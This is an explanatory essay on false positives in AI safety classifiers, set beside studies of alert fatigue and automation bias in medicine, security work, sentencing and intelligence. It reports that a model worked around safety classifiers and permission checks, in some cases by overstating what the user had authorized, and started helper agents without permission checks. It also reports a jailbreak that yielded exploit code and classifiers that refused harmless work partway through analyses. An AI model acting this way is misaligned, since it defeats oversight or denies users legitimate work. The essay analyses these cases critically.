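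The same flag also had different consequences in different products. Anthropic's apps switched to Opus 4.8 automatically and told the user. Developers who connected their own software to Fable 5 got a refusal by default, labeled with a category such as biology, and had to turn on the fallback themselves.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that a classifier that has flagged a request may fire again when the user switches back from the weaker model, because the original request is still in the conversation. A log would then show two flags for the same request.

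Anthropic also charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has produced any output, to make coordinated attacks on its safeguards more expensive. It does this for requests flagged for biology, distillation or the development of advanced AI models because, it says, these categories had its lowest false positive rates as of September 2026. Limiting the charge to the more reliable flags sensibly matches consequences to evidence, but Anthropic's help page doesn't give the rates, so customers can't judge whether the flags are reliable enough to justify it.

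### A safeguard that users could not see

Fable 5 launched with another safeguard, aimed at people who use the model to develop competing advanced models. Anthropic feared that Fable 5 could speed up developers with weaker safety measures. According to the original description, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 would still answer a flagged request, such as one about infrastructure for training large models. But Anthropic would make the answer less effective, without notifying the user, by altering the prompt, the model's activations or the model itself.

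Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. AI researchers still objected strongly. A visible fallback shows users that a classifier fired and which model they are getting, but the hidden safeguard delivered a weakened answer that looked like Fable 5's best answer. A researcher might abandon a good idea because of such an answer, or an agent might store it for later use. People flagged by mistake also couldn't complain, which removed one of the main ways a company discovers false positives.

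In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's technical reason for keeping a safeguard secret. People can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, and that takes time to get right. An invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. The trade-off is probably real, but outsiders could not check the number of false positives.

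Within two days of the launch, Anthropic apologized for making the wrong trade-off and announced that flagged requests of this kind would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. Interconnects had asked why Anthropic didn't use a visible classifier, as it did in other areas. It welcomed the change but thought it only partly repaired the damage to trust. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the category.

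The change also largely failed to address an objection from Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI. According to Goldman, Howard complained that Anthropic allowed itself to use its best model for frontier research while hindering others. A notice tells the others that they are getting less help but doesn't restore that help.

### The dispute over a wide safety margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest argument for the safety margin. Because every classifier misses some harmful requests, the company made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than in any earlier launch.

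The wide margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, many of which unlock only one narrow behavior. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier will often reach only requests that are very likely harmless. A crude classifier was also available right away, while Anthropic estimates that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the model's release by weeks or months. The argument assumes that false alarms do fairly little harm, since Opus still answers the flagged requests.

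Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, 2026. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30.

Anthropic later found that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the demonstration. It concluded that the jailbreak had reached only the safety margin. If so, the report was weak evidence of a dangerous new capability but had an enormous effect. But this is Anthropic's account of a decision that hurt its business, and the government may have had reasons the account leaves out. Anthropic has since begun drafting a common severity scale for jailbreaks with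 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

Before Fable 5 returned on July 1, Anthropic added a classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. On a software engineering test run by Mercor, which evaluates models on professional work, the returning model scored 54.8 percent, roughly 10 points lower than in June. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3 percent, so Fable 5 had lost about half of its lead. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier. Scores on office tasks hardly changed, which fits that explanation. Anthropic says the blocked technique had given attackers nothing they couldn't get from weaker models.

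Critics of the wide margin object that it most affects biologists and security experts, who are the most likely to trigger the classifiers and have the most legitimate use for the blocked abilities. Goldman quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who formerly co-led Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, as arguing that concentrating such capabilities slows scientific progress. Even Andrej Karpathy, who had joined Anthropic a month earlier and praised the model, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch". Interconnects found the visible filters frustrating but considered them consistent and within Anthropic's rights.

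False alarms also do more harm when the model works as an agent. LatchBio, which tests models on biological data analysis, found that Fable 5.1, the September successor, still refused many harmless tasks. On most of its benchmarks, more than half of the refusals came after the analysis had begun. In a typical interrupted run, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens. Forty percent of these runs had opened a file in a format used for data on individual cells. LatchBio recommends turning on a fallback model to avoid losing the work. Anthropic's assumption that false alarms do little harm is weaker here, because stopping halfway through an analysis may be more disruptive than switching models after a single question.

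### What an 85 percent drop in fallbacks means

In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier. The company rewrote the rules for what it should catch, describing harmless uses in detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then produced new training data from the rules. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 percent.

If the retrained classifier flags mostly requests that the launch classifier would also have flagged, about 85 percent of the launch classifier's biology fallbacks affected requests that Anthropic would now let Fable 5 answer. At most about 15 percent affected requests that Anthropic still wants to block, and many of those will be legitimate questions about toxicology or drug design. A flag from the launch classifier was therefore very weak evidence of danger, as Anthropic had publicly said it expected.

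A company can reduce fallbacks by raising the classifier's threshold, which also lets more harmful requests through. It can instead train a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless requests, or narrow the definition of what the classifier should catch. Anthropic says the new classifier makes finer distinctions, and reports checking that it would still generally fire on harmful and dual-use research. A drop in fallbacks alone can't show how much each change contributed. Working that out would require comparing the old and new classifiers' detection rates on the same harmful requests.

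### Benchmark scores that mix two models

Fallbacks also made it unclear which model's ability a benchmark measured. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions, many on subjects that Fable 5's classifiers covered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports two scores from the testing firm Vals AI. Fable 5 ranked 2nd with 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions Fable 5 had refused, and 94th with 55.56 percent when every refusal counted as a wrong answer.

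Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the firm sent refused tasks to Opus 4.8, which mainly affected GPQA and three other benchmarks. Anthropic reports 94.1 percent for Mythos 5, the same underlying model without Fable 5's additional safeguards.

| What the score measures | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5, tested by Anthropic | 94.1% |
| Fable 5, with Opus 4.8 answering refused questions | 93.18% |
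| Fable 5, with refusals counted as wrong | 55.56% |

The 37.6-point gap between the two Fable 5 scores consists of questions that Fable 5 refused and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. Fable 5 therefore refused at least 37.6 percent of the questions, and at least 89 percent of the answers it gave were correct. The low score reflects how broad the classifiers were and is weak evidence of what the model knows. It is still the relevant figure for a developer who uses Fable 5 for such questions without a fallback.

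Averages can hide the effect. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, its overall index for Fable 5 fell only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, because few of the tasks involved the blocked subjects. Artificial Analysis (2026), another testing firm, recorded fallbacks in about 8 percent of the tasks in its index and included the answers from Opus 4.8 in the score that put Fable 5 in first place. The firm disclosed this, but people who copy the ranking from its site may leave the disclosure out.

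Anthropic did the same with its own scores and also disclosed it. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Fable 5 scored 84.3 percent, compared with 88.0 for Mythos 5 and 82.7 for Opus 4.8. In 20.9 percent of the Fable 5 trials, a safeguard fired and Opus 4.8 completed the task.

It was sometimes hard to tell which model had written an answer. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded a switch between models in a separate log entry and left the answer itself unmarked. Testers who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with another model's work. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported a pass rate of 22.8 percent on tasks Fable 5 handled alone and 17.6 percent on tasks where Opus 4.8 had taken over. The comparison isn't quite fair to Opus, because the tasks that triggered a switch may have been harder.

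Publishing both scores and the number of fallbacks avoids most of this confusion. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) does this for Terminal-Bench 2.1. Fallbacks occurred on 23 of the 267 tasks, and counting those tasks as failures lowers the newer model's score from 85.02 to 79.03 percent. A reader can work out from these numbers that the runs with a fallback solved 16 of the 23 tasks.

### What company-reported rates leave out

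A fallback rate measures how often a classifier fires, correctly or not. Judging the classifier also requires its *true positive rate* (sensitivity) on requests like those of real attackers. One test of Fable 5 comes fairly close to measuring this. On ExploitBench, where models try to build exploits for known flaws in a web browser's engine, the cybersecurity safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. But the requests for exploits were undisguised, and an attacker who hides the purpose or splits the work across accounts may be much harder to detect.

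Published rates of false clearance are even scarcer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 provides some evidence about Mythos 5.1, the version with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5, the weakness that Hu measured in other models. In Anthropic's internal use, monitoring also detected the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. These cases, together with some in which the model started helper agents without permission checks, made up fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored outputs, a figure that excludes any cases the monitoring missed.

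Anthropic has also used "false positive" in two ways. In the Fable 5.1 system card, it means a use that the classifier is not intended to block, and Anthropic reports fewer of these than at Fable 5's launch. Under that definition, blocking a harmless toxicology question is correct if Anthropic intends to block toxicology. But the company's August announcement also applied the term to very low-risk requests inside the safety margin. The nurse's question about ricin could therefore count as a false positive under the August usage but not under the system card's definition.

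None of these figures includes the base rate, so outsiders can't calculate what share of flags are correct. Anthropic could estimate that share by having experts label a random sample of flagged exchanges. If 20 percent of 400 such exchanges turned out to be harmful, the margin of error would be about 4 percentage points. Outside researchers don't have the exchanges to do this, but Anthropic already keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives.

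Even accurate measurements of a classifier don't show what happened to the people it flagged. The nurse may have received a good answer from Opus, or given up and guessed. She may have reworded the question until it passed, which would count as one fallback and one success. Account bans and police referrals need separate counts, including how many the company later reversed. To learn whether the weaker model's answers were good enough, researchers could compare them with Fable 5's answers to the same harmless questions and ask users whether they got the help they needed.

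## Field studies of alert fatigue and experiments on human reviewers

A human reviewer who reads the nurse's whole conversation can give her flag its proper weight. Whether reviewers do this depends on habits they form over thousands of cases.

Researchers have studied two of these habits in hospitals and security teams. *Alert fatigue* is the tendency of people who receive many false alarms to dismiss the true ones too, so true alarms lose authority they have earned. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the evidence at hand contradicts it, which gives wrong verdicts unearned authority.

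### Drug alerts that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug electronically, the hospital's software checks the order against the patient's record. If it finds a possible problem, such as another drug that interacts with the new one, it shows an alert. The doctor can change the order or *override* the alert and continue.

Doctors override most alerts about interacting drugs. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, reports override rates of 49 to 96 percent across health systems, with a median of 87 percent. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023) counted 7,098 of these alerts at one hospital, where doctors overrode 92 percent. It also cites rates of 58, 88 and 95 percent in early studies and 91, 94 and 96 percent in recent ones, so some twenty years of development don't seem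 to have lowered the rate. In the hospital records examined in *Characterization and validation of electronic medical record data for pharmacoepidemiologic research* (2026), staff received 850,672 drug alerts in 2023 and overrode 98 percent.

A high override rate doesn't prove that reviewers are careless. The 2025 review describes a medical center whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92 percent of which were clinically insignificant. Out of 1,000 such alerts, doctors who acted on exactly the 80 that mattered would have the same override rate as doctors who acted on 80 at random, of which only about 6 would matter. The center withdrew the system and later introduced a version that produced 75 percent fewer alerts.

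Some alerts fire for reasons that have little to do with danger. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (2025) describes one meant to help nurses identify suicidal patients. It fired if the patient's problem list included a diagnosis such as depression, whatever the reason for the admission, and gave the nurse no way to act on the alert. Another alert, about checking a new inpatient's medication, could fire when an outpatient clinician opened the record.

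Doctors seem to be more selective when alerts are rarer and more specific. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* (2025) examined 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain painkillers. Doctors overrode 882 of the alerts (37 percent), and 845 of those overrides were for patients who had taken such painkillers before. Presumably the doctors reasoned that patients who had tolerated the drug before would tolerate it again. For everyone else, the override rate was about 4 percent. The overall override rate was 40 percent in both 2020 and 2024, so there was no sign of growing fatigue.

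### How false alarms teach people to dismiss true ones

Suppose a reviewer receives 1,000 flags, of which 10 are true. A reviewer who read them all carefully would catch 9 of the 10. But one who dismissed every flag unread would be right 990 times, and might never learn about the 10 true flags they missed. Each false alarm also makes the reviewer more inclined to expect that the next one will be false.

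After a few months, the reviewer may open only one case in five. If the choice is random, the reviewer catches about 2 of the 10 harmful cases, and the log lists the other 8 as reviewed and dismissed. A later stage that relies on these dismissals gives them the weight of human decisions, although in most cases nobody looked at the evidence.

Field data fit this account. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* (2022) cites research linking low acceptance to repeated inappropriate alerts, and the 2025 review cites a study in which clinicians paid less attention to each alert as the number per visit rose. These are correlations, though. Patients who set off many alerts often take many drugs, and their doctors may already know about the interactions. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (2024) mentions poor visual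 design and inconsistent drug databases as reasons for overrides, so fatigue is probably only part of the explanation.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, is a leading cause of death in US hospitals, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. A 2021 validation by outside researchers, summarized in *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, found that the model caught 33 percent of sepsis cases and that 12 percent of its alarms were correct.

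The model's use of antibiotic orders as an input was a likely weakness. Doctors who order antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so an alarm triggered by the order partly repeats their own suspicion while appearing to be a second opinion.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model rescored every patient every 15 minutes. For a fair comparison, the researchers chose a threshold for each health system at which the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

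| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Threshold, on a scale from 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was clearly better than the old one, but about three-quarters or more of the patients it flagged still did not have sepsis. At the same sensitivity, only 7 to 14 percent of the patients the old version flagged had sepsis.

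The thresholds also differ widely. A score of 30 would set off an alarm in Michigan and Oregon but not at Emory or MetroHealth. Each health system had adjusted the model to its own patients, so a doctor who didn't know where a transferred patient's score came from could easily misread it.

Hospital managers and ward staff may have different impressions of the same model. At Emory, 25 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, but Wong and colleagues found that only about 4 percent of the individual alerts there were followed by sepsis within four hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports that many validation studies evaluate such models per patient. A manager who reads the per-patient figure will expect roughly one alarm in four to be true, but a nurse who sees every alert would get about 24 for each one followed by sepsis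 within four hours. The nurse's experience determines how ward staff respond. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce the number of alerts, but most of the remaining ones would still be wrong.

An alarm can also produce the evidence used to confirm it. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered antibiotics and a culture (a laboratory test for microbes), and an alarm can prompt those orders. They acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change when the new version arrived. A moderation team that counts every ban as a confirmed violation has the same problem if the flag influenced the decision to ban.

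### Security alarms that are correct but useless

Analysts in large organizations' security operations centers examine alarms about possible network intrusions. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 from seven centers. Fourteen of the 20 survey respondents agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and two disagreed. The title comes from an analyst who estimated that 99 percent of the center's alarms were false, though the team still had to look at them. Others had better tools or easier networks, and one respondent reported 50 real threats in 200 alerts.

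Many of these "false" alarms were technically correct. One center monitored a shop that sold a "drop table", apparently a piece of folding furniture. "Drop table" is also a command that deletes part of a database, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. Analysts call such cases *benign triggers*. The alarm correctly detected the words, but they weren't a sign of an attack. The violence flag on the war film was a similar case. The detector arguably worked as designed, but the analysts would still learn to ignore it.

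Centers receive too many alerts for analysts to read each one carefully. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) covers 115 million alerts from one center over four years, or nearly 80,000 a day. Some respondents to Alahmadi and colleagues' survey worked in teams of fewer than 20 that received over 100,000 alerts a day. Even 20 people reading that many in an eight-hour shift would have less than six seconds for each. Centers therefore use software to combine related alerts before an analyst sees them.

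The analysts gave more weight to alarms that drew on several sources and to alarms whose rules they had written themselves. They had little respect for commercial tools whose logic was secret and whose alarms came with a generic one-sentence description. It is sensible to discount a tool with a poor record, but doing so can also lead analysts to dismiss its true alarms.

This may have happened at the US retailer Target in 2013, when hackers stole customers' credit card data. A newly installed tool detected the malware, and a team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Target's staff had also turned off the tool's automatic deletion of malicious files. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the team may have been skeptical of the alarm. In any case, the alarm gained weight at the first human stage and lost it at the second, without any new evidence.

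Analysts also pass on alarms they don't believe. Interviewees who worked for firms that monitor other companies' networks described pressure to report anything suspicious, because a missed attack could make them look incompetent or lead to a fine. The customer then receives an alarm that an expert seems to have confirmed, when the expert may only have been afraid to dismiss it.

A reviewer's verdict can be right even if the reasons given for it are wrong. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese, 2026) reports a study in which 12 employees of one security operations center reviewed real alarms from their own network. In 83 percent of cases they correctly judged whether the alarm was a true security problem, but they could hardly ever justify the decision correctly. With so few participants, the percentage is only a rough guide. But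 if the pattern is common, asking reviewers to write down their reasons will produce many records that only look like evidence.

### Reviewers who follow a wrong suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 breast X-rays on the standard scale. Each image came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

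| Radiologists | Images rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Images rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11 people) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of the radiologists could see the images, so they could have checked every suggestion. The very experienced group resisted the wrong suggestions best, but even its members were wrong more often than right. Every image came with a suggestion, so the gap may also reflect help from correct suggestions, and the table doesn't show how much of it comes from the harm done by wrong ones.

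AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later eye-tracking study in which ten readers examined breast X-rays without AI and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. When the tool missed a cancer, the absence of a mark made readers more likely to miss it. On those images, their median sensitivity fell from 71 percent without AI to 39 percent with it.

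The readers' eyes also rested on those images slightly less often and for slightly less time, but the differences were only a few percent, which seems too little to explain such a large drop. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the tool hadn't marked it.

On images where the tool wrongly marked something, however, the readers' specificity, or the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, rose from 21 to 39 percent. The same readers could therefore dismiss a false mark but still trust the tool when it missed a cancer. The test set contained 40 cancers in 60 cases, a far higher proportion than in ordinary screening, and the readers always did the reading with AI second.

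Automation bias also affects people who know the risks. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases.

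Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for those given partly wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If all of that came from the three cases with errors, doctors lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70 percent of participants consulted the advice, so the loss was probably greater for those who did. Every doctor in the trial had received the training, so the trial can't show whether the training helped.

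People can also give good advice too little weight. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), doctors with access to a language model did not reason significantly better than doctors without it, although the model alone scored higher than both groups. Current models are much stronger, so these trials are out of date as measurements of AI, but their findings about people may well last longer. As a model's mistakes become rarer, following its advice is right more often, and reviewers get less practice at noticing when it is wrong.

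### Conditions that favor each error

Trusting a source too much and discounting it too much can both start from a reasonable inference that its past accuracy predicts its future accuracy. The ten correct suggestions at the start of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment led people to trust the source, while a month of false sepsis alarms led people to discount the alarms. In both situations, people let the source's record outweigh the evidence in the case before them.

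People with heavy workloads probably choose whichever response is quickest. A doctor with a patient waiting can override an alert and continue as planned. A moderator whose screen already shows "violation" may find it easier to agree, particularly if disagreeing requires a written explanation. In the eye-tracking study, median reading time rose from 25 seconds for images without marks to 34 seconds for images with four or more, so alarms also take time that reviewers need for other cases.

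Expertise gives some protection against automation bias, as the very experienced radiologists showed, but experts may also dismiss more alerts. In the study of painkiller alerts, emergency staff overrode 4 percent and rheumatologists, who treat chronic joint disease, overrode 57 percent. We can't tell from the raw percentages whether the rheumatologists knew more about these drugs, were more tired of the alerts, or had more patients who had taken the drugs before.

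Reviewers need to see the evidence to correct a verdict without guessing, but the radiologists had the evidence and still mostly went along with the wrong suggestion. Reading the case before seeing the score may help, because the reviewer then has an independent opinion to compare with the score.

### Alarms graded by likelihood

A *likelihood alarm* has several levels that indicate how probable it is that the danger is real. It is meant to preserve some of the information that a yes-or-no flag discards. The detector in the earlier example raised 50,090 flags, of which 95 were true. Its 2,055 highest-scoring flags contained 60 of the true ones. If the detector marked these 2,055 as "likely", a reviewer could read 4 percent of the flags and see 63 percent of the harmful exchanges it had flagged.

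The other 35 harmful exchanges would be among some 48,000 flags marked "less likely". *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (2026) suggests how people might treat these flags. The hospital software it studied had three levels of alert for questionable prescriptions.

| Level | Alerts | Prescriptions intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
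| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Doctors responded differently to different grades of alert, and they ignored nearly all of the reminders. Some kinds of prescription problem got through more often because the hospital had downgraded their alerts to reminders. People can therefore treat a low grade as a clearance, even if the designers meant "look at this when you have time".

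These levels reflected how serious a problem was, not how likely it was to be real, so the figures don't test likelihood alarms directly. The name "mandatory" also suggests that doctors had little choice at the top level. If so, the 96.9 percent reflects what the software allowed more than the doctors' judgment. The painkiller alerts are weaker but more relevant evidence. Doctors overrode 39 percent of alerts for patients whose genes moderately slowed the breakdown of the drugs and 30 percent for those with the slowest breakdown, so they seem to have responded somewhat to the strength of the genetic evidence.

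The Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) suggests showing radiologists how confident the AI is. The tool in the eye-tracking study displayed a score from 0 to 100 with each mark. On one healthy X-ray it made three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly reported a suspicious area fell from six of ten to two. The low scores may have reassured them. But scores can't help with a cancer the tool doesn't mark, and those cases did the most damage.

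### Written warnings on a risk score

Courts have tried to limit a score's authority by attaching a warning to it. Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with three risk scores, all high, from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview.

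The report cautioned that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison. The prosecutor still used them to argue about the sentence, as the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) recounts. The judge then ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment.

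The judge later said that the COMPAS score had only corroborated the other factors and that the sentence would have been the same without it. But COMPAS draws on the criminal file, so a high score partly repeats the history the judge had already counted, which makes it weaker corroboration than a separate source would be.

The Supreme Court upheld the sentence but restricted the use of such scores. According to the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, judges may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A score may help a judge assess whether an offender can live safely under supervision, but it may not settle the question. Any report that contains COMPAS scores must also state these limits and include five cautions:

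- The company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs different factors.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody had yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population.
- Its developers intended it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

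These cautions give readers much of what they need to judge how much weight the score deserves as evidence. One justice added in a separate opinion that judges may consider a score but not rely on it. That distinction is hard to enforce, because a judge who relied on a score can sincerely believe that it only confirmed an existing view. Another justice complained that the court had not understood COMPAS, and that the lawyers on both sides could answer few questions about how it works.

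Engel and Grgić-Hlača (2021) tested the court's warnings in *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations*. They recruited 878 Americans with jury experience and used 50 past cases in which the researchers knew whether the defendant had reoffended within two years. Participants who saw the warnings changed their risk estimates and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. They also got no better at identifying the defendants who went on to reoffend.

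Rewriting the warnings in plain language made essentially no difference, and neither did telling participants how inaccurate the predictions were. Participants did follow the advice less when strong graphical warnings were combined with feedback and payment for correct answers, but mostly where the advice was closer to the truth.

This outcome makes sense because the same warning appears on every score, so readers can't use it to tell which scores are wrong. They can respond by trusting all the scores less, which may be right if they had trusted them too much, but that doesn't help them separate good advice from bad. The word "unverified" in Hu's experiments was more useful in principle because it described one particular claim.

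The participants were not judges, and nobody's freedom depended on their answers. A judge who has to explain a sentence in public may take a warning more seriously. But the judge in Loomis's case cited the score even though the report contained a warning, so there is little reason to expect a standard warning to have much effect by itself.

### How far the findings apply to AI moderation

Real harm is rare in AI moderation, and that is the main condition for alert fatigue. If clinicians tire of sepsis alarms when 13 to 26 percent of the flagged patients have sepsis, moderators are unlikely to keep reading flags that are correct 0.19 percent of the time, as in the earlier example. A cascade can prevent this by removing most false alarms before a person sees them, so how tired reviewers get depends on how many false alarms the last automatic stage lets through.

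The override rates probably don't apply to moderators. A doctor who overrides an alert already has a plan for a patient they know something about. A moderator has no such plan, has never met the user, and may know less about the subject than the user does. The nurse, for example, knows more about ricin than most people who might review her question. In these ways, moderators are more like the inexperienced radiologists than the doctors who dismiss drug alerts, so automation bias may be the greater danger once a case arrives with a confident label.

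Moderators also get less feedback than hospital staff. A patient with untreated sepsis usually gets worse within days, and the staff find out. A moderator who dismisses a true warning may never learn what the user did next, and one who wrongly bans a user will learn of the mistake only if the user appeals and somebody checks. With so little feedback, experience can make reviewers faster and more confident without making them more accurate.

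In one respect, security work is more like moderation than hospital work is, because security analysts and moderators both face opponents who adapt. An attacker could flood a review team with harmless messages that set off alarms, then send the harmful one while the team is clearing the queue. Patients don't do this, so hospital studies may underestimate how badly a tired review team can fail.

The experiments on automation bias included far more wrong suggestions than a good system would make, such as 12 out of 40. The experiments needed that many errors to study, but the drop in accuracy therefore applies to cases with a wrong suggestion, not to the reviewers' work as a whole. A company could measure its own reviewers by slipping cases with known answers into their queue, some with a misleading score and some with none. If reviewers reach the right answer much less often with the misleading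 score, they are submitting the machine's verdict as their own.

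## How intelligence agencies handle confidence, and where it failed

Intelligence agencies also pass uncertain signals through several stages. One officer interviews a source, another writes up the interview, an analyst combines it with satellite images, and a president reads a summary. US agencies have rules for keeping doubts attached to claims as they move between stages, and many of those rules are a response to a 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons.

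In September 2002, while the US government was considering war with Iraq, several senators asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the country's intelligence agencies. The agencies put it together in about three weeks, starting with text from older papers. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the invasion in March 2003, searchers found none of the expected stockpiles.

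The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) compares the estimate with the evidence behind it. The committee's staff interviewed more than 200 people and tried to ignore postwar discoveries until they had examined the prewar material. They found that most of the major judgments either overstated the evidence or were not supported by it.

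### From a tanker truck to 500 tons

One error the committee described was *layering*, which means building an assessment mainly on earlier judgments, with little new reporting. The committee accepted that this is often useful, but it goes wrong when analysts don't carry forward the uncertainties of the earlier judgments.

The clearest example began in 2002, when analysts learned that a tanker truck of a type used for decontamination was parked at an ammunition store in al Musayyib, a barracks of Iraq's Republican Guard. Iraq had used such trucks when it stored and moved chemical weapons before the 1991 Gulf War. Cargo trucks were also coming and going.

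| Judgment | Main reason for it | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The truck may indicate chemical weapons | Iraq's use of such trucks before 1991 | They also served as water trucks for fire safety |
| Iraq may have moved chemical munitions in spring 2002 | The truck and the cargo traffic | No other reporting confirmed it, and most similar traffic elsewhere looked conventional |
| Iraq has resumed making mustard gas and three nerve agents | To move chemical munitions, Iraq must have made the chemicals | The munitions could have been old |
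| Iraq may have up to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, much of it new | The resumed production | Earlier estimates were 100 tons or less |

The third step is especially weak because, even if the trucks were carrying chemical munitions, these could have been left over from before 1991. United Nations inspectors had been unable to account for 550 shells filled with mustard gas, and in 1998 they judged that Iraq's mustard gas was still usable. Analysts named the four chemicals based on what Iraq had made in the past and what they thought it could still make.

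The agencies had seven reports that Iraq had resumed production, but analysts didn't consider them highly reliable. The analysts told the committee they had relied largely on the activity at al Musayyib instead.

A conclusion can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is likely. Suppose there was a 60 percent chance that the trucks carried chemical munitions, a 70 percent chance that this meant new production, and a 70 percent chance that new production had added hundreds of tons. The chance that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 29 percent. The total probability of a stockpile that large could be higher, because Iraq could also have built it up in some other way. But a reader who sees only the conclusion, marked "probably", can't tell that it depends on three uncertain steps.

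### Caveats that did not reach the summary

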